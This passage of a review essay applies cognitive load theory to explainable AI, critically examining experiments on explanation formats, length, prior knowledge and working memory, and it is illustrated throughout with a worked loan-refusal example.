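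Its lead over LIME in judging explanations is harder to report because the paper is inconsistent. The difference is not significant in the results text (p = 0.120), but the table of tests gives p = 0.018 and the discussion treats the difference as significant. In the table, 0.120 is the p-value for the comparison of bleeding judgements, so the results text probably has the wrong figure. Fox and Rey quote that text, so they seem to understate the support for their own prediction.

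Even with that correction, the support is weak. Fox and Rey made their "prediction" after the results were out, and the theory is flexible enough to fit several outcomes. For example, they counted it against LIME that it draws its markings directly on the image. If LIME had come out best, someone could have credited the same feature, because it is the usual remedy for split attention.

The data don't isolate the effect of presentation either. The three methods calculate different things and can mark different parts of an image. Knapič and colleagues suggest that CIU marked the important area more accurately than LIME, which would help people however the explanation was drawn. They didn't measure cognitive load. Their times cover the whole study, including the images people judged before seeing any explanation, so some of SHAP's extra seven minutes may have nothing to do with SHAP. Cognitive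 load also doesn't easily explain why people were more satisfied with SHAP than with LIME, even though SHAP took them longer.

In a better test, researchers would present the same SHAP values in two layouts, only one of which splits readers' attention, and predict in advance which layout readers would perform worse with.

### Four formats for doctors

Experiments that compare formats come closer to showing what the presentation adds. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung conditions with the help of a conversational AI system. The doctors had up to 90 seconds with a patient's history, symptoms, test results and scans. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, could open an explanation of it, and chose one of three diagnoses. Each doctor saw 40 cases, with explanations shown as a decision tree, a flowchart,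 a table or text with the key evidence highlighted. The cases were grouped into blocks, and the AI made more mistakes in half of them.

| Format | Load (NASA-TLX) | Correct diagnoses | Seconds per case | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 97.3% | 93.0 | 4.05 |
| Table | 7.34 | 96.8% | 88.2 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 96.4% | 91.7 | 4.17 |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 95.5% | 105.7 | 3.53 |

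The doctors rated the tree as significantly less demanding than each of the other formats. One reason people gave for preferring it was that they didn't have to switch between blocks of information, which sounds like split attention. Chu and colleagues had expected the table to have the lowest load.

Accuracy fell with each increase in load across the formats, but the differences were not significant. Each format was used for 220 diagnoses, so the gap in accuracy between the tree and the flowchart is about four diagnoses. Because nearly all the diagnoses were correct, the study had little chance of detecting an effect on accuracy, and its result doesn't show that there is none.

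Diagnostic accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the doctors understood the explanation, because a doctor could reach the right answer from the patient's file without following the AI's reasoning. The presentation may not have been the only thing that varied, either. Chu and colleagues suggest that the flowchart was demanding because it had more nodes and paths to process. If those contained extra information, some of the extra load was intrinsic.

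Doctors' speed with the tree depended on how often the AI was right. When the AI was reliable, doctors using the tree were the fastest, at 79 seconds per case. When the AI made more mistakes, they took 107 seconds, compared with 91 for the table. Chu and colleagues think that some formats led to more checking when the AI was unreliable. If so, the extra time may have been useful, and a designer who judged the tree by speed alone would treat careful checking as a flaw.

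Highlighted text was the most popular format and had the highest trust ratings, although it was not the least demanding. Eight doctors preferred it, while five preferred the tree. Several reasons for choosing highlighted text were about familiarity, including that it resembled what the doctors normally read in clinical work.

### A chart, rules or a paragraph

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust a simulated egg cooker. The recommended settings came from Bayesian optimisation, a method that tries some settings and uses the results to choose which to try next. The recommendations were slightly off, so people had to correct them within five attempts to get a perfect soft-boiled egg.

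Everyone cooked three eggs with only the recommended settings. They then cooked three more with an explanation of which settings to change, given as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. Each group had 71 people. The text was almost the same as the rules written out as sentences, with the same settings and ranges.

Format made no significant difference to success, the number of attempts, self-rated understanding or workload. Participants succeeded with only 54% of the eggs even with explanations, so unlike the doctors, they had plenty of room to do better or worse. The lack of a difference is therefore more informative here than in the medical study. Still, with 71 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

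Having an explanation at all seemed to matter more. Success rose from 29% to 54%, and average mental demand on the NASA-TLX fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100, although the combined workload score did not change significantly. Earlier research is divided on whether explanations reduce load. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) contrasts an argument that any explanation can reduce cognitive effort with a study that found no difference in load between people given explanations and those given only the AI's output.

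The comparison in the egg study is seriously flawed because the block without explanations always came first. People had already practised on a training egg and three others before they saw an explanation, and practice could account for some of the improvement. The explanations also made the task itself smaller, because they showed which settings to leave alone, and the rules and text gave ranges for the rest. The drop in mental demand therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations were easy to read.

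Format may not have mattered because these short explanations left working memory to spare. That explanation would be consistent with cognitive load theory, but it would have been more convincing if it had been predicted before the results were known. Chakraborty and colleagues also only asked people whether they understood the recommendations and the machine. They acknowledge that having just cooked a good egg may have made people feel they understood.

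### Shorter explanations and several at once

If repetition and irrelevant detail waste working memory, shortening an explanation should help. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, tested this on a very small screen. They showed 44 people first-person videos, each 30 seconds long. A simulated smartwatch then recommended an action, such as opening an app, and people accepted or dismissed it.

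In one condition, the watch displayed its reasons in ordinary sentences that people could scroll through. In another, it showed only four short items with icons: the wearer's apparent goal, activity, location and the object they were using. People with the short version decided about 2.7 seconds sooner and rated the effort of reading it 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. They did not report less effort in deciding what to do or in understanding how the AI arrived at its recommendation, and their self-rated understanding was about the same.

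It isn't clear how much of the saving came from presentation. The short version needed no scrolling, which is a matter of layout, but it also left out details that participants said they wanted. Cutting the loan letter to "debt, missed payments" would also make it faster to read, but only by removing information.

The short version also made people about 7 percentage points more likely to accept the recommendation than the full text did. Some of these extra acceptances could have been overreliance, because the system's confidence was low for half of the recommendations, and human coders had rated such recommendations as much less likely to be correct. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the extra acceptances were of good or bad advice.

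Another version hid the explanation behind a button unless the system was unsure. It still took less effort to read than the full text, but 30 of the 44 participants complained about the extra work of using it.

Longer explanations can be more persuasive than shorter ones. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada gave people explanations in Japanese for a recommended route. People accepted the advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly between 100 and 300 characters. Acceptance doesn't measure whether people understood the reasons for the advice.

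The opposite approach is to offer several kinds of explanation together. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies of trust in AI, reports that this raised cognitive load and slowed people down. Both findings fit the idea of redundancy, but each rests on a single paper, and the same three researchers wrote both papers. Abramson and colleagues warn about shared authorship when they discuss two interface studies with four authors in common, but they don't do so for these two papers.

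*Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*, another paper by the same researchers (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), suggests that how much to show depends on the task. On a simple visual task, showing only the AI's answer improved trust and performance. On a complex one, adding a heatmap of where the AI had focused helped, provided the heatmap was easy to interpret. A heatmap is presumably redundant unless people need more than a glance to check the answer.

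### Whether lower load went with better understanding

None of these experiments shows that people did better on a test of understanding when they found an explanation less demanding. The doctors reported different loads but made equally accurate diagnoses, and the people with smartwatches only rated their own understanding. Knapič and colleagues tested understanding by asking people to spot wrong explanations, but did not measure load. COGAM comes closest to a direct comparison. People in that study read the bar chart faster than the full curves but made larger errors with it.

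Most of the load ratings also don't measure extraneous load separately. *Embedded vs. Situated* (2026), a study of augmented-reality feedback for training facial muscles, did use three questions about how hard it was to get the necessary information from the display. The answers differed significantly between display methods, so people can notice this kind of load when asked about it.

A study could use the loan example to combine the same questions with a test. Every group would get the same five weights, the score and the threshold. One group would see a chart with the names beside the bars, a second would see a chart with a separate key, and a third would see the first chart with a table and a paragraph repeating it. Everyone would rate how hard it was to find what they needed, then answer the question about missed payments. If the theory is right, the second and third groups should report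 more extraneous load and answer wrongly more often than the first. A fourth group, whose chart lacked the heading "Points", might also answer wrongly more often, but without reporting extra load.

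## Germane load, or the effort that builds understanding

A clear layout frees working memory, but the reader still has to use it. Two applicants can receive the same well-designed table of points. One looks at the score and puts the letter away, while the other tries to work out why the lender refused the application. In the original theory, the second applicant's effort is germane load. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this effort counts as a load.

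### What the applicant has to build

An applicant can find out whether a clean payment record would have been enough by combining three numbers, and can then forget them. With a schema of how the lender weighs debt against missed payments, they could answer that question and several others. Without the deductions for debt and missed payments, the applicant would have 64 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 68 points, which is 8 more than the lender requires. They can therefore lose up to 8 points on the two together and still get the loan. They lose 9 for debt alone, so even a perfect payment record would not have been enough. They lose 7 for missed payments, so they would have got the loan with a debt deduction of 1, as in the counterfactual. An applicant who sees this can think about an allowance of 8 points and the two deductions that use it up, instead of five weights.

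Readers can build the schema by explaining the decision to themselves, for instance by finishing the sentence "A clean payment record wouldn't have helped because...". Psychologists call the benefit of this the self-explanation effect. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues found that students who explained more of the steps in worked physics examples to themselves later solved more problems. This doesn't prove that the explaining helped, since good students may simply do more of it.

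Predicting a new case is a stricter exercise because the reader can turn out wrong. Suppose another applicant is average in everything except debt, which lowers their score by 3 points, and missed payments, which lower it by 2. A reader who has learned only that the lender dislikes heavy debt might expect an approval, but the score is 59, so the lender refuses.

Comparing cases can show what a single factor does. If two applicants differ only in debt, and one scores 52 and the other 60, the 8-point gap must come from debt. If their missed payments differ too, the reader can't tell which factor caused the gap.

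An ordinary refusal letter offers little help with any of this. It contains one case, and nobody checks the applicant's reasoning.

### A third load, or a use of working memory?

In the 1998 theory, germane load takes up working memory in addition to intrinsic and extraneous load. A designer should therefore cut extraneous load and then encourage readers to use the freed capacity for germane load, as long as the total stays within the limits of working memory.

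The difficulty is to say which effort is germane without already being intrinsic. To see that debt alone uses up the allowance, the applicant has to consider the 68 points, the threshold and the 9 points together. Those are interacting elements, and the theory has already counted them as intrinsic load. Sweller therefore proposed in 2010 that germane load is just the working memory a person devotes to intrinsic load. Slava Kalyuga argued along similar lines in 2011 that the theory needs only two loads. The additive claim then loses a term:

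intrinsic load + extraneous load ≤ working memory capacity

The change can affect what the theory predicts. Suppose, in made-up units, that an applicant has a capacity of 7, the letter's content takes 4 and its layout takes 1. On the 1998 account, 2 units remain for building a schema. If a worse layout takes 3 units, nothing remains, so the applicant can follow the letter but learns nothing from it. On the revised account, the worse layout still leaves the 4 units that the content needs. Following the letter is already the work that builds a schema, so the applicant should still learn something. An experiment could in principle decide between the two accounts, but it would need to measure the loads far more precisely than anyone can now.

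The three-load version gives designers separate questions to ask about the content, the layout and the reader's effort. It also provides a name for what distinguishes the two applicants with the same letter. However, it makes results too easy to explain. When people work harder, a researcher can credit germane load if they learn more and blame extraneous load if they learn less.

The two-load version makes that harder, and it describes both loads in terms of element interactivity. But it can't by itself account for the applicant who puts the letter away. The letter imposes the same intrinsic load on both applicants if they know equally little about credit, so they must differ in how much working memory they choose to devote to it. A keen reader can also devote more than the letter requires, for example by imagining how the lender would treat a friend. This extra effort is very close to what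 the 1998 theory called germane load, so the revision changes how the loads are added up more than it changes the advice to designers. It also doesn't solve the problem of getting readers to report this effort separately from the other loads.

A lender could add the question "Why would a clean payment record not have been enough?" to its letter. The 1998 theory treats the effort of answering as an additional load. On the revised account, the question either directs spare working memory to facts already in the letter or gives the applicant more facts to consider, which raises intrinsic load. Both versions imply that the question can help an applicant with spare working memory and overwhelm one without it, so the advice about prompts changes little.

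### The applicant who reads one letter

All of this assumes that the reader has something to learn, but someone who has just been refused a loan may read the letter once, in a bad mood, to find out whether to complain, apply again or go elsewhere. If germane load is the effort of building lasting knowledge, they have no obvious reason to make that effort.

The best reply, which draws on the revised definition, is that understanding even this one refusal takes working memory, whether or not the applicant remembers anything next week. Many applicants can also use the knowledge later. For example, someone who plans to pay off debt for six months and reapply needs to remember what the payments are for.

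This reply holds for comprehension but not for most of the techniques that help people learn. Practice at predicting new cases helps people who have new cases to judge, and the applicant has only their own. They can also reread the letter instead of remembering it. If they want to know about their payment record, the lender could write "With no missed payments you would have scored 59, which is still too low." The applicant then wouldn't need to do the calculation or learn the schema. But for a loan officer who reads the system's explanations every day, half an hour spent learning how it treats debt could save time on hundreds of files.

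One experiment suggests that people can benefit from an explanation without any such practice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) used data they had collected online from 4,302 people in 2019. Each person saw one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus", and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. Some had no help, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer and the words that had most influenced it. At least three people judged each sentence in each condition, and the researchers compared the majority answer with an expert's.

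Explanations helped most with sentences that the majority had got wrong without AI. For these sentences, explaining the AI's answer raised the share of correct majorities from 76.4% to 88.9% when the AI was right, and from 25% to 50% when it was wrong. Genc and colleagues think that a poor explanation, such as one that treats the word "left" as a sign of abnormality, leads people to doubt the AI and then their own first impression. But they estimated first impressions from the answers of people who had no AI instead of recording each person's own, so the data can't show that anybody changed their mind.

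The abstract also states that explanations were more effective when the AI was confident, but the regression table shows the reverse. The estimated effect was 0.686 on the log-odds scale when the AI's confidence was low, and a non-significant 0.053 when it was high.

The experiment measured whether people classified a sentence correctly, not how much load they experienced or whether they understood the AI. Pointing to the decisive words may simply have reduced extraneous load by saving people a search. Still, the result suggests that a one-off reader can use a short explanation without having time to build a schema of the system.

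### Learning over many cases

People who see many explanations have a better chance of building understanding. Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems*, taught 249 novices to recognise breast cancer on mammograms. In each of ten rounds, everyone studied one image with cancer and one without, both correctly labelled, and then judged four unlabelled images. For 127 participants, the labelled images also highlighted the areas that had most influenced an AI's classification. The researchers used only images that the AI had classified correctly and whose highlights matched medical experts' annotations, so these explanations were unusually good.

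Both groups improved, mostly within the first few rounds. In the last round, people who had studied with highlights judged 84.65% of the images correctly, and the others 82.37%. Each person judged four images in that round, so the gap is about one extra correct answer for every eleven people. The overall effect of the highlights has a p-value of 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Spitzer and colleagues call it significant. Comparing labelled pairs of images seems to have taught people most of what they learned, with or without an explanation.

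The novices were also building a schema of cancer, not of the AI. They didn't know that an AI had made the highlights, and nobody tested whether they could predict its answers. Similarly, a trainee loan officer could learn from a system's explanations which applicants tend to default and still have a poor idea of when the system goes wrong.

In a pilot with 15 people, the researchers found that teaching with more than one image of each kind per round could overload working memory. They included a questionnaire on cognitive load in the main study but report no results from it, so readers can't tell whether the highlights reduced how much people had to search or led them to think harder.

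### Taking a schema to another system

A schema is most useful when it applies beyond the cases that produced it, although people can also apply it where it doesn't belong. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) extended the earlier work on incremental explanations from unusual houses to new AI systems. In its first experiment, 400 participants learned the weights that explained one AI's predictions and then had to understand a related AI. In the health version, the first AI estimated diabetes risk and the second estimated heart disease risk. Another version involved two kinds of air pollution.

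Some participants got no explanation of the second AI, some got a separate list of its weights, and others saw how each weight had changed. For example, body mass index counted about as much for heart disease as for diabetes, and age counted 1.6 times as much. Wang and colleagues report that people who saw the changes were the best at predicting the second AI's results and recalling its weights. One would expect this if people could adjust an existing schema instead of building a new one.

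The advantage was less reliable in a second experiment with 222 participants, where the two AIs used different inputs. One might use body mass index and the other height and weight, so the explanation needed a grid of numbers to connect the inputs. In the health version, people given the grid were no better than people given a separate list at predicting the second AI or recalling its weights. In preliminary interviews, a nursing student and a public administration student couldn't make sense of the grid at all.

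In the interviews, people who had no explanation of the second AI tended to reuse the first AI's weights, even though these were now wrong. An applicant who has carefully worked out how one lender treats debt could make the same mistake with the next lender. The effort they put into understanding the first letter would then leave them confident but wrong about the second.

Wang and colleagues write that the explanations of changes imposed a higher cognitive load, but they report no measure of load. They did ask how easy the explanations were to use, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

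### Effort that doesn't build understanding

Designers often add sliders and other controls to explanations in the hope that active readers will learn more. This is hard to test fairly because interactive explanations usually also give people more information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to keep the information equal. They gave 64 students, all from technical subjects, half an hour to work out how a classifier used five inputs with the meaningless names A to E. Everyone could choose from ten cases and generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked.

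One group had no further control. For a second group, the software randomly varied which inputs the counterfactuals were likely to change. The third group controlled this with sliders and could exclude an input. All three groups then answered questions that had right answers, such as which inputs mattered and how the classifier would treat a new case.

| | No control | Random settings | User's own settings |
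|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with no control, but they found the task more demanding and frustrating and did no better on the test. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that they spent their effort on operating the tool, which would make that effort extraneous in the theory's terms. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed with the NASA-TLX. The task may also have been too easy for extra thinking to help, and with about 21 people per group, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The groups also didn't have exactly the same information, because excluding an input can produce counterfactuals that the fixed settings would rarely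 show, but this should have favoured the sliders, so it can't explain why they didn't help.

The people who had worked hardest rated their own understanding lowest, although their test scores were about the same as everyone else's. A designer who relied on those ratings would have concluded that the sliders did harm.

Lower effort doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 people who work with machine learning a model that predicted income from census data, and asked them five multiple-choice questions about it. A control group had to find or write code to produce their own explanations. Two other groups had static charts, and two had interactive tools.

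| | Minutes | Effort (NASA-TLX, 1 to 7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanations | 19.65 | 4.16 | 59.2% |
| Charts from a transparent model | 3.90 | 3.29 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 4.63 | 3.49 | 42.4% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.25 | 4.47 | 40.9% |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.64 | 4.72 | 41.7% |

The charts reduced effort, but people didn't use the saved capacity to check their answers. Kaur and colleagues call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough, and it can lead to overreliance. They had written some of the wrong options to look right at a glance. In one question, for example, a participant could wrongly conclude that someone had a low income because they had never married.

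The researchers had expected the interactive tools to encourage more careful thought. Instead, people found these tools about as much work as having no explanations, and were as inaccurate as the people with charts. One participant complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". The control group and the What-If Tool group reported similar effort, but the control group was more accurate by over 17 percentage points. Labeling the control group's effort germane and the other group's extraneous would mean inferring the kind of load from the result.

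The control group may have done better for other reasons. They spent four to six times as long on the questions and used about twice as many hints as the people with charts. The hints can't fully explain the difference, because people with interactive tools used just as many and did no better. The participants were also practitioners, averaging more than three years of machine-learning experience. Frequent contact with such systems gives people a reason to build a schema, but it doesn't ensure that they build one on a given task.

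### Making people explain before they continue

Software can require people to explain things to themselves if they won't do so voluntarily. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested this on 78 novice programmers, who had 90 minutes to build an app for scheduling courses. One group of 26 wrote the code by hand, another used an AI freely, and the third used the same AI but had to explain its code before inserting it.

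A second AI graded each explanation from 1 to 5. Participants needed a 3 to pass, which required describing how the parts worked together and why, not just what the code did. For example, "I added a button" would fail, while an explanation of why the app must wait for the database before updating the screen would pass. Anyone who failed got two or three guiding questions and tried again. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

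Everyone then lost access to AI, and the experimenter planted a bug in their app. A course would appear on the schedule and vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | Score of the finished app | Minutes to build it | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65.2% | 88.4 | 18 of 26 (69.2%) |
| AI, no restrictions | 92.4% | 48.2 | 6 of 26 (23.1%) |
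| AI, explanation required | 89.1% | 64.6 | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |

The two groups that used AI built apps of similar quality, but the participants who had explained the code were far more likely to repair it. Sankaranarayanan attributes this to germane load, but the study did not measure germane load. Sankaranarayanan inferred it from the same repairs it is supposed to explain.

The people who had to explain also took 16 minutes longer to build their apps, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing down may itself have helped them. A fourth group that had to wait before inserting code but didn't have to explain anything would have tested this.

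The wording of the task is another problem, because participants had to answer "How does it handle state updates?" before inserting code, and the bug later affected state updates. Of the people in this group who repaired the bug, 64% said they knew where to look only because of this requirement. It may have drawn their attention to one part of the code without improving their understanding of the rest. The guiding questions probably taught them something too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of self-explanation.

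Six people repaired the bug after using the AI freely. On average they had asked it 4.2 questions about why the code worked as it did, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. This comparison has the same weakness as the early evidence from physics students, because the better programmers may have asked more questions.

### AI that raises effort on purpose

The compulsory explanations fit a broader proposal by Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024), in *AI as Extraherics*, that AI systems should deliberately raise germane load by asking questions or offering other points of view where most systems would give an answer. The name comes from a Latin verb meaning "to draw out". The paper reviews 50 papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and sorts the prototypes into eight strategies, including questioning, debating and simulating another person's situation.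 It contains no experiment.

A bank could use the questioning strategy to train loan officers. The system would hide its recommendation, ask whether debt or missed payments matters more for this applicant, and show the points only after the officer had answered. Over many files, the officer would get the practice and feedback needed to build a schema. Yatani and colleagues mention a simpler example, in which software disabled menu commands and people learned the keyboard shortcuts sooner. The restriction is annoying at first but helps anyone who uses the program for years.

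Answering questions is a nuisance for an applicant, who won't have years to benefit from the effort. Applicants who ask why the lender refused them and get a question back may reasonably suspect that the lender is avoiding an answer. Even among the programmers, who had a practical reason to understand their code, 72% of those who had to explain it found the requirement annoying or an obstacle at first. A lender could give the reasons first and make the questions optional, so that only applicants who want to understand more make the extra effort.

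The proposal also depends on the 1998 definition, under which a designer can add germane load as a separate type of load. On the revised account, the system can only give people more to think about or persuade them to spend working memory on what is already there. To check whether the system has succeeded, Yatani and colleagues suggest a modified NASA-TLX in which one question, about how hard a person had to work to understand the contents, is meant to measure germane load. A loan officer thinking carefully could give a high rating, but so could an applicant struggling with a badly written letter.

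## How prior knowledge changes the load

A loan officer's schema can turn the table of points into one familiar pattern, while a first-time applicant has to relate five facts to one another. How much this helps depends on the question. The officer won't be surprised by the refusal, but general experience of credit isn't enough to determine whether a clean payment record would have led to approval. An officer who uses this lender's software every day also knows that approval takes 60 points, so they read a score of 52 as "8 short". They then have only two elements to compare, the 8 and the 7 points for missed payments, while the applicant has three.

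Schemas help less with unusual cases but may still help a little. Later research on chess found that stronger players remember even randomly arranged pieces slightly better, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. A loan officer reading an unusual file, such as one for a high earner with no debts and many missed payments, may likewise recognise parts of it but not the whole.

### The expertise reversal effect

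If experts have fewer elements to deal with, they may not need the help that novices need. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed research on teaching and found that techniques that worked very well with inexperienced learners could lose their benefit with more experienced ones, or even make them do worse. For example, novices tend to learn more from studying a worked solution than from solving the problem themselves, while more advanced learners tend to learn more from solving it.

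The usual explanation is that guidance becomes redundant once readers know what it contains, but experts still use working memory to check it against their own knowledge. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2017), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, treat this as a change in element interactivity that comes from the learner instead of the material. Motivation could also produce the same result. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, mentions that extra support may make experts feel less autonomous.

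"Expertise" here means narrow knowledge of a particular task, not professional standing, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains. A bank manager who has never seen a feature attribution could therefore count as a novice. An applicant could be an expert by their third letter from the same lender.

A reversal also requires that the added material harm knowledgeable readers, not just help them less. Suppose that adding definitions to the loan letter raises the share of applicants who answer a question correctly from 50% to 70%. If loan officers stay at 90%, the benefit depends on prior knowledge, but it would take a drop, say to 80%, to show a reversal. An easy question could hide the harm because nearly every officer would get it right, so the experimenter should also record reading times.

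### Credit, AI and this lender's software

Studies of explainable AI often divide people into experts and novices without distinguishing what they know. A person may know the subject (here, credit), AI (such as what a weight or a base value is), or the particular system (such as how this lender's software treats debt). People can easily have one kind of knowledge without the others. The practitioners whom Kaur and colleagues tested, for example, knew machine learning but were new to the model.

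Each kind of knowledge makes a different part of the letter redundant. Take the version of the lender's software in which the penalty for missed payments depends on debt. The theory predicts roughly the following:

| Text added to the letter | Who needs it | Whom it should slow down |
|---|---|---|
| "Existing debt" includes what you owe on credit cards | First-time applicants | Loan officers |
| The points show how you differ from an average applicant, who scores 64 | Anyone new to feature attributions, perhaps including loan officers | Data scientists |
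| Missed payments cost 7 points if your debt is high and 2 if it isn't | Anyone new to this software | Officers who use it every day |

A loan officer from another bank doesn't need the first addition but does need the third. An experiment that put all three additions into one letter and compared "experts" with "novices" could therefore find no average difference, even if every prediction in the table were right.

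The predictions about slowing people down also assume that readers can't skip what they already know. The officer can ignore a glossary at the end of the letter, but the applicant has to go back and forth to use it. Putting definitions inside the sentences spares the applicant that effort but makes the officer read them. Whether a reversal appears may depend on where the designer puts the definitions.

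### Does knowing the subject reduce the benefit?

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) compared 11 experts, who averaged 15 years of operational experience, with 10 students near the end of their training. Both groups worked on simulated conflicts between aircraft, for which an algorithm proposed new routes. One display showed only the proposed solution, and the other added a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had tried, with safe routes in green and dangerous ones in red.

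The researchers estimated workload from brain activity recorded through electrodes on the scalp. Their index divides the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which increases with workload, by the strength of alpha waves further back, which decreases. Workload was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), even though that display contained more information. It fell by about the same amount for experts and students (p = 0.939 for the interaction between explanation and expertise).

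A sample of 21 people is too small to prove that expertise made no difference, even with such a high p-value. The published variances imply that workload fell by about 0.17 on the index, and that the fall could have been up to about 0.3 larger in either group than in the other. A difference of 0.3 would mean that one group had nearly all the benefit.

The students were hardly novices either, since they had finished almost all their training. Cartocci and colleagues didn't record speed, accuracy or errors, so it isn't clear whether the heatmap made the proposals easier to check or led people to check them less. In interviews, the students generally preferred the heatmap, while the experts came to favour the plain display and warned that a heatmap could clutter the screen. Expertise reversal would lead us to expect this split, but it appeared only in stated preferences.

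Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, had a much larger sample and a cruder measure of knowledge. They asked 573 people to guess whether street photographs came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each of ten guesses, participants saw the answer of an AI that had been right 88% of the time in testing. For 281 of them, LIME also highlighted the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI. The researchers classed the 340 people who had visited Germany or Israel as having more prior knowledge. (One trip to Munich would have been enough.)

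Explanations raised ratings of how informative the feedback was by about 0.29 standard deviations among the 233 people with less knowledge and by 0.03 among those with more. People in later focus groups thought that the highlights often repeated what knowledgeable users already knew. This sounds like redundancy, but there was no sign that the repetition did any harm. If anything, explanations improved the more knowledgeable group's guesses slightly more, adding about a third of a correct answer in ten, compared with about a quarter for the less knowledgeable group. Förster and colleagues had predicted that the less knowledgeable group would gain more.

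Even the difference in ratings is uncertain. Förster and colleagues tested whether each group's effect differed from zero, but not whether the two effects differed from each other. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives p = 0.13 for the difference in informativeness and about 0.5 for the difference in correct guesses. Förster and colleagues also relied on people's own ratings of how much they had learned, which had no significant relation to how well they guessed. They did not measure cognitive load.

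Ghai and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, found that explanations helped people who knew more about the subject and hurt those who knew less, the opposite of expertise reversal. In active learning, a model picks the cases it is least sure about and asks a person for the answers. In this study, 36 people recruited online judged whether customers earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only a customer's details, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the features that counted most. Everyone first did 20 practice cases, which the researchers used to measure how well they knew the subject.

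Adding explanations to the model's predictions made people who had done well in practice more accurate and people who had done badly less accurate (p = 0.03 for the interaction). The weaker participants became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Without a schema of what affects income, they may have been unable to see that a weight was implausible, so the chart gave them another reason to agree. This overreliance was especially harmful because the study used only the cases that were hardest for the model. With easier cases, novices might have benefited from agreeing.

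### Does experience with AI raise the load?

Ghai and colleagues also asked participants how much they knew about AI, separately from how well they judged incomes. They measured workload with two NASA-TLX questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. With an early version of the model, workload averaged 2.08 for participants who saw only the customer's details and 3.00 for those who saw explanations. However, explanations raised workload only among people with experience of AI (β = 1.30, p = 0.04 for the interaction).

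The researchers suggest that these people were able to examine the explanations more carefully. In the 1998 version of cognitive load theory, that would be germane load. But someone who already understands feature weights might also tire of going through 40 charts of them, which would be extraneous load from redundancy. A rating of total workload can't distinguish the two, and the researchers did not test how well people understood the explanations.

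In this study, "experience" meant very limited knowledge of AI. Of the 36 participants, 11 reported no knowledge and 19 knew only basic concepts. If the researchers drew the line at no knowledge, there were only about four inexperienced people per condition. The comparison group saw neither a prediction nor an explanation, so some of the extra work may have come from judging the prediction. The researchers also tested several outcomes against three personal characteristics, so one or two p-values just under 0.05 could easily have occurred by chance.

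One comment does illustrate what knowledge of AI can add. A participant objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000", although the model had predicted less. The chart included a base value, which was strongly negative because most people earn less than 80,000. An applicant who didn't understand the 64 in the loan table could be just as puzzled.

### Working memory capacity is a separate matter

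People also differ in how much they can hold in mind, regardless of what they already know. Prior knowledge lowers the left side of the inequality from the first section, while a larger working memory raises the right side. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025) expected people with more working memory capacity to want explanations more, because they would be better able to think about them.

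In one study, 215 adults memorised the positions of three to six numbers at a time on a grid of nine boxes. They also read about AI systems that detect skin cancer, set the price of car insurance and choose social media posts. They rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for them to understand how each system reached its decisions.

The age-adjusted correlation between memory scores and these ratings was 0.013 for skin cancer, −0.008 for insurance and −0.073 for social media. None was significant, and with 215 people, a true correlation much stronger than 0.2 is unlikely in any of the three cases. What was at stake seemed to matter more, as the average rating was 7.31 for skin cancer and 7.56 for insurance, but 6.20 for social media.

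Nobody in the study read an explanation, so this result doesn't count against cognitive load theory. A person with a small working memory may want as much as anyone else to know why a lender refused them, but then fail to follow the letter explaining the decision. The scenarios were also hypothetical for nearly everyone, and only six people had any experience of AI in car insurance.

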